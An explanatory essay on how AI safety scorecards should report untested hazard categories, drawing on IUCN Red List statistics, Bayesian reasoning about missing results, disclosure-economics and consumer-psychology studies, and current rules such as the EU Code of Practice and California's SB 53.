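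OSHA makes an exception for cancer, genetic mutations and harm to reproduction, where companies must start from what they know about the ingredients. One likely reason is that a test of a diluted mixture can easily miss a rare or delayed effect. A short test of a finished AI product could also miss a rare but catastrophic failure, so known dangers in the underlying model should still count toward the product's safety grade.

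### Species counted three ways

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction. When it has too little information to judge a species' risk, it labels the species "Data Deficient". The species stays on the list, and readers can see that its risk is unknown. Many AI scorecards would instead leave the cell empty or omit the row.

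The gap becomes a problem when IUCN wants to report what share of a group, such as mammals, is threatened. The statistical tables from IUCN (2016) give three figures for this share. The formulas below use *N* for the number of living species that IUCN has evaluated, *T* for the number it classes as threatened and *D* for the number that are Data Deficient.

| Estimate | Formula | What it assumes about Data Deficient species |
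|---|---|---|
| Lower | *T* / *N* | None are threatened |
| Best | *T* / (*N* − *D*) | They are threatened as often as the others |
| Upper | (*T* + *D*) / *N* | All are threatened |

The lower and upper figures are the ends of a score range in Manski's sense, and the best estimate comes from rescaling. The range is *D*/*N* wide, so IUCN can narrow it only by learning more about the Data Deficient species. In a group of 1,000 species with 200 threatened and 150 Data Deficient, the three estimates are 20%, 23.5% and 35%. The best estimate is much nearer the lower end here, and it is always nearer that end when fewer than half of the species with enough data are threatened.

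*More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened by extinction* (Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on whether the middle assumption holds. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on species that IUCN had been able to assess, then applied it to 7,699 Data Deficient species. The model uses conditions where a species lives to estimate whether it is threatened. According to *The unknown extinction risk of understudied species*, a post about the study, IUCN classes 28% of the species with enough data as threatened, while the model predicted that 56% of the Data Deficient species are threatened.

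The share of Data Deficient species predicted to be threatened with extinction varies by animal group. Scientific American reports 85% for amphibians, 62% for insects, 61% for mammals and 59% for reptiles.

These figures show how far off rescaling can be. The 7,699 Data Deficient species made up 17% of the IUCN data that Borgelt and colleagues used. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 species with the same proportions, 830 have enough data, and about 232 of these are threatened. The lower estimate is 23%, the best estimate 28% and the upper estimate 40%. If 56% of the 170 Data Deficient species are threatened, the true share is 33%. The best estimate is about five percentage points too low, but the true share is still within the range.

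The predictions may be wrong. GBIF's *More than half the species in the IUCN Red List's Data Deficient Category Face Risk of Extinction* reports that the model was right for 85% of the species with known status. If 28% of those species are threatened, a model that always predicted "not threatened" would be right 72% of the time, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The model's accuracy on Data Deficient species is unknown, because the test covers only species whose status is already known. Checking an imputation method by hiding a chatbot's known scores has the same limitation. The model also needs data on where a species lives, so it can't be used for the least-known species.

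If the predictions are right, they show that the gaps in the data are not completely random, because Data Deficient species live in more dangerous conditions. They don't quite show that the data are missing not at random in the statistical sense, because the model includes those conditions. It treats the data as missing at random, which means assuming that a Data Deficient species is as likely to be threatened as an assessed species in similar circumstances. The real share of Data Deficient species that are threatened could be higher than 56% if being close to extinction also makes species hard to study, or lower if biologists tend to assess species they already believe to be in trouble.

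Craig Hilton-Taylor, the head of the Red List, said in AFP's *Half of species not assessed for endangered list risk extinction* (2022) that IUCN knows some Data Deficient species are at risk and accounts for this in its calculations. It does, but its best estimate assumes that these species are threatened at the same rate as species with enough data to assess. A later IUCN report (2024) keeps that assumption for its best estimates and also gives the lowest and highest possible figures, so that readers can see how much the estimates depend on it.

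The Red List is the clearest model for reporting a range, but its middle figure is harder to apply to AI. IUCN estimates a share of thousands of species, so many individual errors cancel out. They are unlikely to cancel out in a grade for one chatbot with two missing categories. AI developers can also hold back bad results, whereas species can't choose whether biologists study them. An estimate that treats untested hazards like tested ones may therefore be even less reliable for AI than for amphibians.

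## Whether readers take silence for safety

Readers make their own guesses about missing results, whatever rule the grader uses, and often don't notice they are guessing. Working out what a careful reader should conclude helps us judge those guesses.

### What a missing result should mean

Suppose 20 of every 100 AI systems have a serious hazard, such as a willingness to help with biological weapons. A test finds the hazard in 80% of the systems that have it and never gives a false alarm. If developers test all 100 systems, the test catches 16 of the dangerous ones and misses 4. The 80 safe systems all pass, so 84 systems have a clean result and 4 of them are dangerous. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

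P(hazard | clean) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.84 = 4.8%.

If nobody has run the test, the reader has learned nothing and the chance is still 20%.

A missing result is a stronger sign of danger when developers decide what to publish. Suppose the developers of 50 out of 100 systems run the test and publish only clean results. Of the 50 tested systems, 10 are dangerous, and the test detects 8, whose results go unpublished. The 50 untested systems have no published results either, and 10 of them are dangerous. Of the 58 systems without a published result, 18 are dangerous, or 31%, compared with 20% of all 100 systems.

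Silence can also be evidence of safety. Suppose an outside laboratory tests the same 50 of the 100 systems, publishes only the failures, and issues 8 warnings. Of the 92 systems without a warning, 12 (13%) are dangerous.

| What the reader sees | Systems | Dangerous | Chance of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result, when half are tested | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Nothing, when only failures get published | 92 | 12 | 13% |
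| Nothing, when nobody tests | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Nothing, when only clean results get published | 58 | 18 | 31% |

The same blank can therefore mean a 13% or a 31% chance of the hazard, depending on who publishes which results. It is less reassuring than a clean test in all of these cases.

How bad silence looks also depends on how common testing is. If *p* is the share of systems with the hazard, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *t* the share of developers who test and publish only clean results, then

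P(hazard | silence) = *p*(1 − *t* + *ts*) / (1 − *t* + *tps*).

With the figures above, the chance is 24% if a quarter of developers test, 46% if three-quarters do and 67% if nine-tenths do. If every developer tests, only those with a failure to hide stay silent, so the chance is 100%. A missing result should therefore worry a buyer much more for a hazard that almost every developer tests for than for one that hardly any can test for.

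The formula assumes that dangerous systems are equally common among developers who test and those who don't. If careful developers are more likely to test and to build safe systems, silence is an even stronger sign of danger. With 5 dangerous systems among the 50 tested and 15 among the 50 untested, the chance that a system is dangerous when its developer is silent rises from 31% to 35%.

Real readers rarely know any of these numbers, but they could at least get the direction right. Economists have worked out what would happen if they always did.

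### Why sceptical readers would force disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller can't gain by hiding bad information if buyers are sceptical enough. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) illustrates the argument with films that studios withhold from critics. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and studios withhold every film below 50. Audiences work out that a withheld film averages 25, so any studio with a film above 25 does better by showing it to critics. The withheld films then average 12.5, so more studios show theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst film is withheld.

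The same reasoning applies to the five developers from the section on calculating scores, whose systems would get 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test. If all five are silent, a sceptical reader expects 60 from each, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The silent systems now average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 follows. Only the 20 remains hidden, and readers can infer it. Publishing spreads down from the best systems because readers fill each gap with the average of the *hidden* scores. The grader in the earlier example used the average of the *published* scores, so hiding spread from the worst system to all but the best.

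This conclusion depends on several assumptions. Publishing must be free, and the published results must be true. Developers and readers must agree on what counts as a good result, and better results must bring in more business. Readers must also notice when a result is missing and know that the developer has it.

AI testing often fails the last of these conditions, because outsiders can't tell a hidden result from a test that nobody ran. Suppose scores again run evenly from 0 to 100, but only half of the developers have run the test. Those who have a score below some cut-off *x* keep it to themselves. The untested systems average 50 and the hidden ones average *x*/2. The process stops where the average of all the silent systems equals *x*, since a developer with exactly that score gains nothing by publishing or hiding it. With the scale running from 0 to 1,

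*x* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*x* × *x*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*x*),

which simplifies to *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, so *x* is about 0.41. Even if every reader were perfectly sceptical, 41% of the developers who had tested could hide their results among the untested systems. If nine-tenths had tested, the cut-off would fall to 24 out of 100. Simply making developers say whether they ran a test would therefore push some of them to publish the result.

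Publishing is also risky if a bad result could end up in a lawsuit, so there could be a fair amount of silence even if readers are sceptical. But there is decent evidence that many readers aren't.

### Players and filmgoers who expected too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when they expect silence not to count against them. Withholding benefited them because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown.

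The players' stated beliefs help to explain this. Senders hid more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and on average their expectations were accurate. Receivers assumed the hidden information was better than it was. Jin and colleagues found this when receivers did not get repeated feedback, which buyers of AI systems usually do not get either. A buyer who assumes that an untested chatbot would refuse to help with a nerve agent could use it for years without learning whether it would.

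Films provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas from 2000 to 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics before release. In later reviews, these films ranked about 32 percentile points below the others on average, so a lack of reviews at release was a strong sign of a poor film.

If audiences understood this, a withheld film should earn about the same as a reviewed film of similar quality. The researchers used a regression to compare the two groups, controlling for critics' and viewers' ratings, advertising, budget, number of cinemas, stars, genre and release date. Withheld films earned about 23% more on their opening weekend and 34% more in total than comparable reviewed films. *To Review or Not to Review?*, a companion paper by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), puts the difference at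 10% to 30% for 1,303 films.

Viewers also rated the withheld films lower than the critics' scores would predict. Brown and colleagues interpret this as disappointment, because people expected an average film and got a bad one.

They caution that the extra revenue may not be an effect of withholding films from critics. Studios choose which films to withhold, presumably those that lose least by it. A film that critics would have loved would be unlikely to earn more if withheld. Horror and suspense films, for example, were heavily over-represented among those withheld. The regression controls for genre, but it can't control for everything a studio knows about its audience.

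The effect is also uneven over time. The withheld films earned 6% more on their opening weekend in 2000–2005, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and 35% more in 2006–2009. The early figure is based on 43 withheld films, and its 95% confidence interval of about −10% to +25% doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for the whole decade.

Brown and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest moviegoers assume studios withhold films from critics at random, so they take a missing review to mean an average film. A studio that expects this withholds everything below average. More sophisticated moviegoers anticipate the studio's choice, and so on. The model fits the revenue figures better than one in which everybody reasons perfectly.

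Studios withheld 6% of films in the earlier period and 18% in the later one, and the model's estimates suggest that they were adjusting to an audience that didn't punish them for it. AI developers could adjust in the same way. The share that agree to submit transparency reports has fallen recently, which would fit that explanation, but a fear of lawsuits would explain the fall equally well.

### Failing to notice what is missing

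The receivers in the laboratory knew the sender was withholding something, and anyone who looked for reviews of a withheld film could see there were none. Readers of a grade may not notice that anything is missing. Consumer researchers call the tendency to overlook missing information and judge confidently from what is there "omission neglect."

*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports three small experiments with American students, designed to find out why this happens. In one, 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the description away and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, the students named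 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four in the other description. Because the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, the difference came from which description the students had read.

Readers seem to do something like rescaling in their heads. If a report covers fraud, hate and self-harm, they may come to think AI safety consists mostly of those three hazards.

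Another of the experiments measured this shift in weights directly. Ninety-eight business students read three good things about a car, such as its reliability, and then divided 100% among the features that matter in judging a car. Half had a list of nine features, and the others had a list of only the three they had read about. Both lists ended with a line for "all other attributes".

| | Nine features listed | Three features listed |
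|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the three described features | 35% | 81% |
| Rating of the car, from −4 to +4 | 0.31 | 1.65 |
| How sufficient the information seemed, from 0 to 9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

(The paper prints the two ratings in the opposite order, but its wording and conclusions make clear which is which.) The ratings differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large gap. Students with the short list could have put the missing 46 percentage points under "all other attributes", but mostly didn't. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues compare this with a 1978 study in which people estimated why cars fail to start. When the researchers removed three of six causes from the list, people gave more weight to the remaining causes instead of to "all other problems".

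A grader who adds the line "other hazards were not tested" may therefore achieve little, since readers seem to give a catch-all line much less weight than they would give the same hazards listed by name.

Comparison also helped in the remaining experiment, in which 83 students read about a car with three good features, either alone or next to another car with six different ones. Those who saw it alone rated it 1.29 on average, against 0.66 for those who saw both, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Seeing the other car made the first one's features seem less important, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that it may also simply have made the first car look worse. This suggests that a buyer who compares an AI system tested on three hazards with one tested on nine is less likely to overrate the first system than a buyer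 who reads only its report.

Expertise also seemed to help. In the bicycle experiment, students who knew little about bicycles named an average of 2.31 of the features they had read about and 1.00 of the others. For the most knowledgeable students, the figures were 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that was not significant. But there were only 18 of these students, so the result doesn't show that experts are immune. And a hospital procurement officer who knows a lot about buying software may still know very little about biological weapons.

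Readers may trust the given information for a better reason than inattention. In ordinary conversation people mention what matters, so a student could fairly assume that the researchers had picked the most important features, and a reader of a safety report could assume that the grader had tested the most important hazards. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because knowledgeable students should then have made the same assumption. The assumption is often false for AI, where graders tend to test what is easy to test.

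Not every study finds omission neglect. Earlier experiments found a "set-size effect", in which people who get less information make more moderate judgements, as they should. According to Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, the effect tends to appear when the same person judges several products with different amounts of information, and to disappear when each person judges only one product.

*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people notice omissions more often when a decision is near and when they think about it concretely. If that carries over to safety grades, someone deciding whether to put a chatbot in a particular school next week should spot more gaps than someone asking whether the chatbot is safe in general, which is the question an overall letter grade leads readers to ask.

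Noticing a gap doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, describe how people who notice missing information often fill it in by inference and then feel more certain than before. A buyer might notice that nobody tested the invented system for biological weapons, see its score of 95 for hate, conclude that its developer is careful, and stop worrying. The buyer would then have imputed the missing result without any of the checks that statisticians recommend.

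### When an unmarked item looks verified

An unlabelled item can seem more credible when others around it carry warnings. When Facebook began to label false news stories as "disputed" in December 2016, fact-checkers could examine only a few of the stories in circulation. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) suspected that readers would assume an unlabelled story had been checked and found accurate.

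They started with a Bayesian model much like the example of the laboratory that publishes only failures. A reader has some initial belief in a headline and some idea of how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they make mistakes. Whatever those values are, a warning lowers the reader's belief and the absence of a warning raises it. If fact-checkers also label the stories they find true, the absence of a label no longer carries any information.

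To test the model, the researchers showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. In one group, six of the 12 false headlines carried a "disputed" label. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases are real but small, about one-hundredth of the scale.

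A follow-up asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a red "FALSE" stamp, which is much harder to miss. One group saw the stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines.

| Share that people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
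| False headlines, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headlines, stamped | | | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The instructions had told people who saw only "FALSE" stamps that some unstamped headlines had not been checked, yet 38% of them said afterwards that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Among people who saw both kinds of stamp, only 16% said so.

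David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "actually perfectly rational", and the numbers support this. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines, so an unstamped headline was more likely to be true than the average headline. In the group with both kinds of stamp, half of the unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp gave no indication of whether a headline was true. Readers go wrong when they treat a weak signal as a strong one, or make the same inference where it doesn't apply.

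Warnings can do harm overall if they cover too little. In the table's figures for false headlines, each stamp reduced sharing by 13.7 percentage points and each missing stamp increased it by 6.4. These effects cancel out when fact-checkers stamp about 32% of false headlines. Below that, total sharing of false headlines would rise if the effects stayed the same size. They might well shrink, since readers who know that few headlines get checked have less reason to trust an unstamped one.

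An AI scorecard could produce the same effect by marking failures in red and leaving everything else blank. If the grader had tested half of the systems for a hazard, a reader who saw a blank should lower their estimate of the chance of that hazard from 20% to 13%, but one who took the blank for a pass would lower it to 4.8%. If the blanks came from developers who withheld bad results, the reader should raise the estimate instead.

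Not everyone has found the implied truth effect. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, ran an experiment in May 2017 with 2,994 people and nine headlines, six of them false. Labels reading "Disputed" or "Rated false" made people doubt the labelled headlines but had no measurable effect on the unlabelled ones. The researchers planned the experiment before seeing the other group's work, so it was not a replication. With fewer people and far fewer headlines than the other study, it could easily have missed a rise of one-hundredth of the scale. The two results are compatible if subtle labels have a very small effect on unlabelled items and conspicuous labels have a larger one.

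Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. It made people somewhat less likely to believe false headlines, but also less likely to believe true ones. The label "Rated false" worked better than the vaguer "Disputed".

General cautions about AI grades probably have a similar weakness. Mattson said at the launch of AILuminate 1.0 that it was only a beginning, which gives readers reason to trust the whole grade a little less but doesn't help them decide where to be careful. MLCommons' note that its grades apply only within the tested scope is more precise, but readers still have to look up the scope.

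### An experiment with AI grades

None of these experiments used AI safety grades, so they are only indirect evidence of how people read them. Bicycles and headlines are familiar, but most buyers don't know what a full list of AI hazards would contain, which could make gaps harder to notice. But many people already distrust AI and may assume the worst about anything a report leaves out. The students also had nothing at stake, and a buyer with a contract to sign might read more carefully.

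A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show people a report on the invented system, which got an A after rescaling, and ask them whether a company should buy it. Each person would see one of five versions of the report, chosen at random.

| Version | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| No note | The A and the scores for fraud, hate and self-harm |
| Footnote | The same, with small print naming the two untested hazards |
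| Visible rows | The same, with "not tested" beside biological weapons and loss of control |
| Score range | The same as the version without a note, plus "54 to 94, depending on missing results" |
| Fully tested | The A and five scores, with 90 for each of the two additional hazards |

If people who see no note are as willing to buy as those who see the fully tested version with five good scores, they are treating silence as safety. If the footnote doesn't make people less willing to buy, a grader can't rely on small print to correct that impression. The score range might make people cautious without telling them which hazards to worry about, so the researchers should also ask what further tests people would want before signing.

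The researchers should ask for the decision, an overall safety rating and a level of confidence before they mention any particular hazard, because a question about biological weapons would draw attention to the gap, just as the list of nine features did for the car. After that, they should ask which hazards the grader had tested.

In the final part of the study, the researchers would give people the figures from the start of this section: 20 in 100 systems are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them. Half of the readers of each incomplete report would learn that no developer had been able to run the test, which makes the correct estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous 20%. The other half would learn that half of all developers run the test and publish only clean results, which makes it 31%. Readers of the fully tested report would learn that the system had passed this test,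 which makes it 4.8%. The researchers could pay people for getting close to the correct answer, and could use their answers to separate those who overlooked the gap from those who noticed it but misjudged what it meant.

The experiment would need about 390 people for each version, or roughly 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. Clayton and colleagues recruited more than that. The effects in the car experiments were two to four times as large, but small studies often overestimate effects, so planning for effects of that size would be risky. A separate group of people who buy software for a living would be worth the effort to recruit. For that group, 100 people for each version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

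The experiment should check whether readers become too suspicious as well as too trusting. In the headline study, "TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had stamped. Similarly, a visible "not tested" could lead buyers to reject a system over a hazard that no developer can yet test for, and to choose a competitor whose report doesn't mention the hazard.

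## Reporting a grade so that its gaps are visible

A buyer who sees only an A for the invented system can't tell that nobody tested it for biological weapons or loss of control. The grader already knows which hazards went untested and can report them without further testing, but has to choose the order and wording carefully and decide whether to give a letter grade at all.

### What to publish, in order

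The grader first gives the list of hazards, with its author, edition and date, and the exact version of the system they tested. They also name any hazards they considered but left off the list, because those won't appear in any later row.

The report then has a row for every category on the list, including those without a result. A blank cell is too ambiguous, because it could be blank for reasons that call for different reactions.

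| Mark | When to use it | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Nobody has run a test on this system | Ask for the test, or arrange one |
| Tested, not published | A result exists, but its owner is withholding it | Ask to see it in confidence, and be wary if the answer is no |
| Not applicable | The hazard can't arise, or the behaviour is harmless in this setting | Check that the stated reason fits the planned use |
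| No result found | An outside grader can't tell whether a test took place | Ask the developer |

Graders who rely on public documents will need the last mark most often.

Words are safer than colours for these marks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three developers' reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its chart uses the lightest of three blues for a criterion that a report did not satisfy, and white for one that did not apply. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li and colleagues) includes a chart of agent benchmarks in which white means that a benchmark does not cover a risk. Someone who had just read the first chart could easily mistake those gaps for risks that did not apply.

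A score of zero also needs an explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scorecard of companies' safety documents, prints each criterion's weight and score beside its heading. One company got 0% for monitoring changes in risk outside its own models, a criterion with a 10% weight. Below the score, the scorecard gives the reason, which is that the company's indicators cover only what its models can do, and the closest relevant passage, with a page number. A reader who thinks that passage deserves half marks can calculate that the change would add five points to the score for that group of criteria.

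Developers can report hazard by hazard too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company Reflection's model, gives a separate verdict for each risk. Reflection notes beside its hacking results that it used the public version of its agent software, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity, so the model might do better with specialised tools. For loss of control, Reflection based its verdict of "Limited" on how people will deploy and oversee the model as well as on test results. That is reasonable, but a label should flag any verdict that doesn't come from test results alone.

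The report should next give coverage, both by count and by weight. For the invented system, both figures are 60% when the categories have equal weights, but coverage by weight fell to 30% under the weights that favoured catastrophic harms. Inapplicable categories drop out of both figures, which gives a developer a reason to argue that an untested hazard doesn't apply. If the invented system's developer got loss of control marked "not applicable", coverage by count would rise from 60% to 75%, past the common 65% minimum, and the bottom of the score range would rise from 54 to 67.5. The grader should therefore print the reason for every "not applicable".

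The report should state its rule for missing results in one plain sentence, such as "We left out untested categories and averaged the rest," because most buyers would not know what "rescaled" means. It should then give the score range, the letter grade at each end, and any assumption that narrowed the range.

The grader decides only then whether coverage is enough for an overall grade. The grader should publish the minimum coverage before testing starts, because a grader who has seen the results may be tempted to change it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to individual tests. To get full credit for explaining what a test can show, a developer must report whether it set the score thresholds before or after running the test.

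### A label for the invented system

A complete label for the system could look like this. The version, date and reasons are invented as well.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall grade | Not issued, because too few hazards were tested |
| Possible overall score | 54 (F) to 94 (A), depending on the missing results |
| Hazards tested | 3 of 5 (60% by count, 60% by weight) |
| Fraud | 90 |
| Hate | 95 |
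| Self-harm | 85 |
| Biological weapons | Not tested: no qualified evaluator was available |
| Loss of human control | Not tested: the grader has not yet chosen a test |
| Rule for missing results | No estimates. The range counts each one as 0, then as 100 |
| Minimum for a grade | 65% of the weight, announced before testing |
| System | Version 2.1 with its standard system prompt, tested in May 2026 |
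| Hazard list | Edition 1, five equally weighted categories |

The decision about the grade is at the top because many people will read no further. The hazard list can go at the bottom because the rows above it already name every category on it. This differs from the order in which the grader worked out the rows.

The bare A comes from averaging the three scores in the middle of the table. A bank can't tell from the A how the system did on fraud, but the label shows a fraud score of 90. A school can see from the label that the system scored lowest on self-harm among the tested categories. A company that plans to connect the system to its payment software can see that nobody has tested the hazard that probably matters most to it, so it knows what to ask the developer.

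The label is less convenient, though, for a procurement officer who wants a single letter for each of ten products, and another grader might supply one. A reasonable compromise is to give letters only to groups of hazards with enough tests. The invented system would get "Everyday harms: A (3 of 3 tested)" and "Catastrophic harms: no grade (0 of 2 tested)". An advertiser quoting the A would then have to leave out "Everyday harms" to hide what the grade covers.

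### When the hazard list changes

A new category can make a system look worse or better even when its behaviour has changed very little. Suppose another invented system averages 82 across all five categories in the first edition. In the second edition, it averages 85 in those five but scores 40 in privacy, a category the grader has added.

| | Edition 1 | Edition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five shared categories | 82 | 85 |
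| Privacy | Not on the list | 40 |
| Average of every category on the list | 82 (B) | 77.5 (C) |

Anyone who compares the two letters will think the system got worse. The grader can prevent this by calculating both editions' scores on the shared categories and leading with the rise from 82 to 85. The privacy score appears next to that comparison for one edition, under its own heading, and joins the overall score in the third edition. The same method works when a grader drops a category, but the grader then needs to recalculate the old score without it.

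Keeping privacy separate for an edition also gives other developers time to run the test. But a delay would be hard to justify for a hazard as serious as biological weapons. In that case, the grader could include the new category immediately and publish the shared-category comparison beside the new grade.

The old grade also needs a correction. The first edition covered 100% of its own list but only five of the six categories on the new one, or 83%. The missing category, privacy, could have scored anywhere from 0 to 100, so the system's old score on the new list would have been between 68.3 and 85, and its B could have been a C or a D.

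A category can also keep its name while the test behind it changes. Reed and colleagues cite the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version that requires one correct answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder version that requires every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

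A grader who compared o1's score on the easy version with o3's on the hard one would report a 15-point fall in a dangerous skill, even though o3 scored nine points higher than o1 on the same version. When a test changes, the grader should run the new version on at least a few old systems. If those systems are no longer available, the grader should mark a break in the series and not compare scores across it.

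### What current rules require

Only one of five prominent rules and proposals, Yu and colleagues' recommendation for benchmark designers, expressly calls for naming the risks a test leaves out. The other four mostly concern the tests that were run.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest among the official rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety chapter, a developer that signs must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, identify which are "systemic", and add the four that the Code specifies. Each systemic risk requires model evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so none should go untested.

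The developer reports all of this to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must describe how the developer identified the risks and give all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also state the conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. The chapter does not expressly require a list of the risks the developer considered and dropped, so the description of the process may omit them.

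The public sees less, because a developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary only has to describe the results at a high level, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A developer doesn't have to publish a summary at all for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model. An outside grader therefore can't count on finding a complete set of results, even for a developer that follows the Code exactly.

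The Code is stronger on changes between versions. It requires every updated report to have a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The same requirements would also suit an overall grade. The AI Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers start in August 2026.

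California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records as enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they conducted under their own safety frameworks, including the results and the extent of outside involvement. The section does not require them to list assessments they did not conduct. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but they do not have to publish risk assessments.

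The law also covers only some hazards. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises its definition of catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. For the invented system, that definition covers the two untested categories and mostly excludes the three tested ones. A grader could use these reports to fill some important gaps, but would learn little about hate or self-harm.

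SB 53 has a good rule for results that a developer withholds. A developer that redacts part of a report must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. This comes close to requiring developers to mark results as "tested, not published". The rule doesn't help with tests that nobody ran, because there is nothing to redact. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised an A for catastrophic safety without testing for it might violate this ban, though the ban doesn't mention grades.

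STREAM goes into far more detail about each test. It has 28 criteria, including the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the margin of error. To get full credit, a developer that used only part of a test must give the original's length and explain how it chose the questions. But the criteria apply only to tests that appear in a report, so a developer that documented its chemistry tests thoroughly and ran no biology tests could still score well. The standard doesn't cover hazards outside chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it directly to judge whether a model is safe.

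STREAM gives no credit for information missing from the report, even if it is available elsewhere, and this rule would be useful for any grade. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on one test is rough because the experts took a harder version. Few readers would have found the experts' scores on their own.

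Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to have a limitations section that names the types of risk it covers and those it excludes, along with its assumptions about how people will use the system. A jailbreak benchmark, for example, would disclose that it leaves out manipulation over several exchanges. Such a section would reveal which hazards a benchmark omits, but not whether a developer had run the benchmark, so a grader still has to add that.

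Li and colleagues propose eight minimum items for benchmarks of AI agents. Several describe the test: the threat it simulates, the powers the agent has, how realistic the environment is and how the designers checked any AI judge. The rest concern results, such as variation between runs, the severity of failures, how often an agent refuses harmless tasks, and whether safety scores track general ability. None of the eight is a list of untested risks, although the paper includes a chart of them. In their survey, 26 of the 45 entries lack a basic figure such as the number of tasks or tools.

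Their own results table reports a gap well. Llama 4 Maverick has a dash under AgentHarm, and the note below explains that limits on access to the model prevented the researchers from finishing the test, so readers can see that the gap had nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

### How a reader can find hidden gaps

The quickest check is to average the category scores and compare the result with the overall score. For the invented system, the three visible scores average 90. If the overall score is 90, the two missing categories had no effect on it. A score of 74 would mean the grader filled each gap with 50, and 54 would mean the grader counted the gaps as zero. This check works only if the grader publishes the scores and weights. If the grader publishes neither, readers have reason to be cautious.

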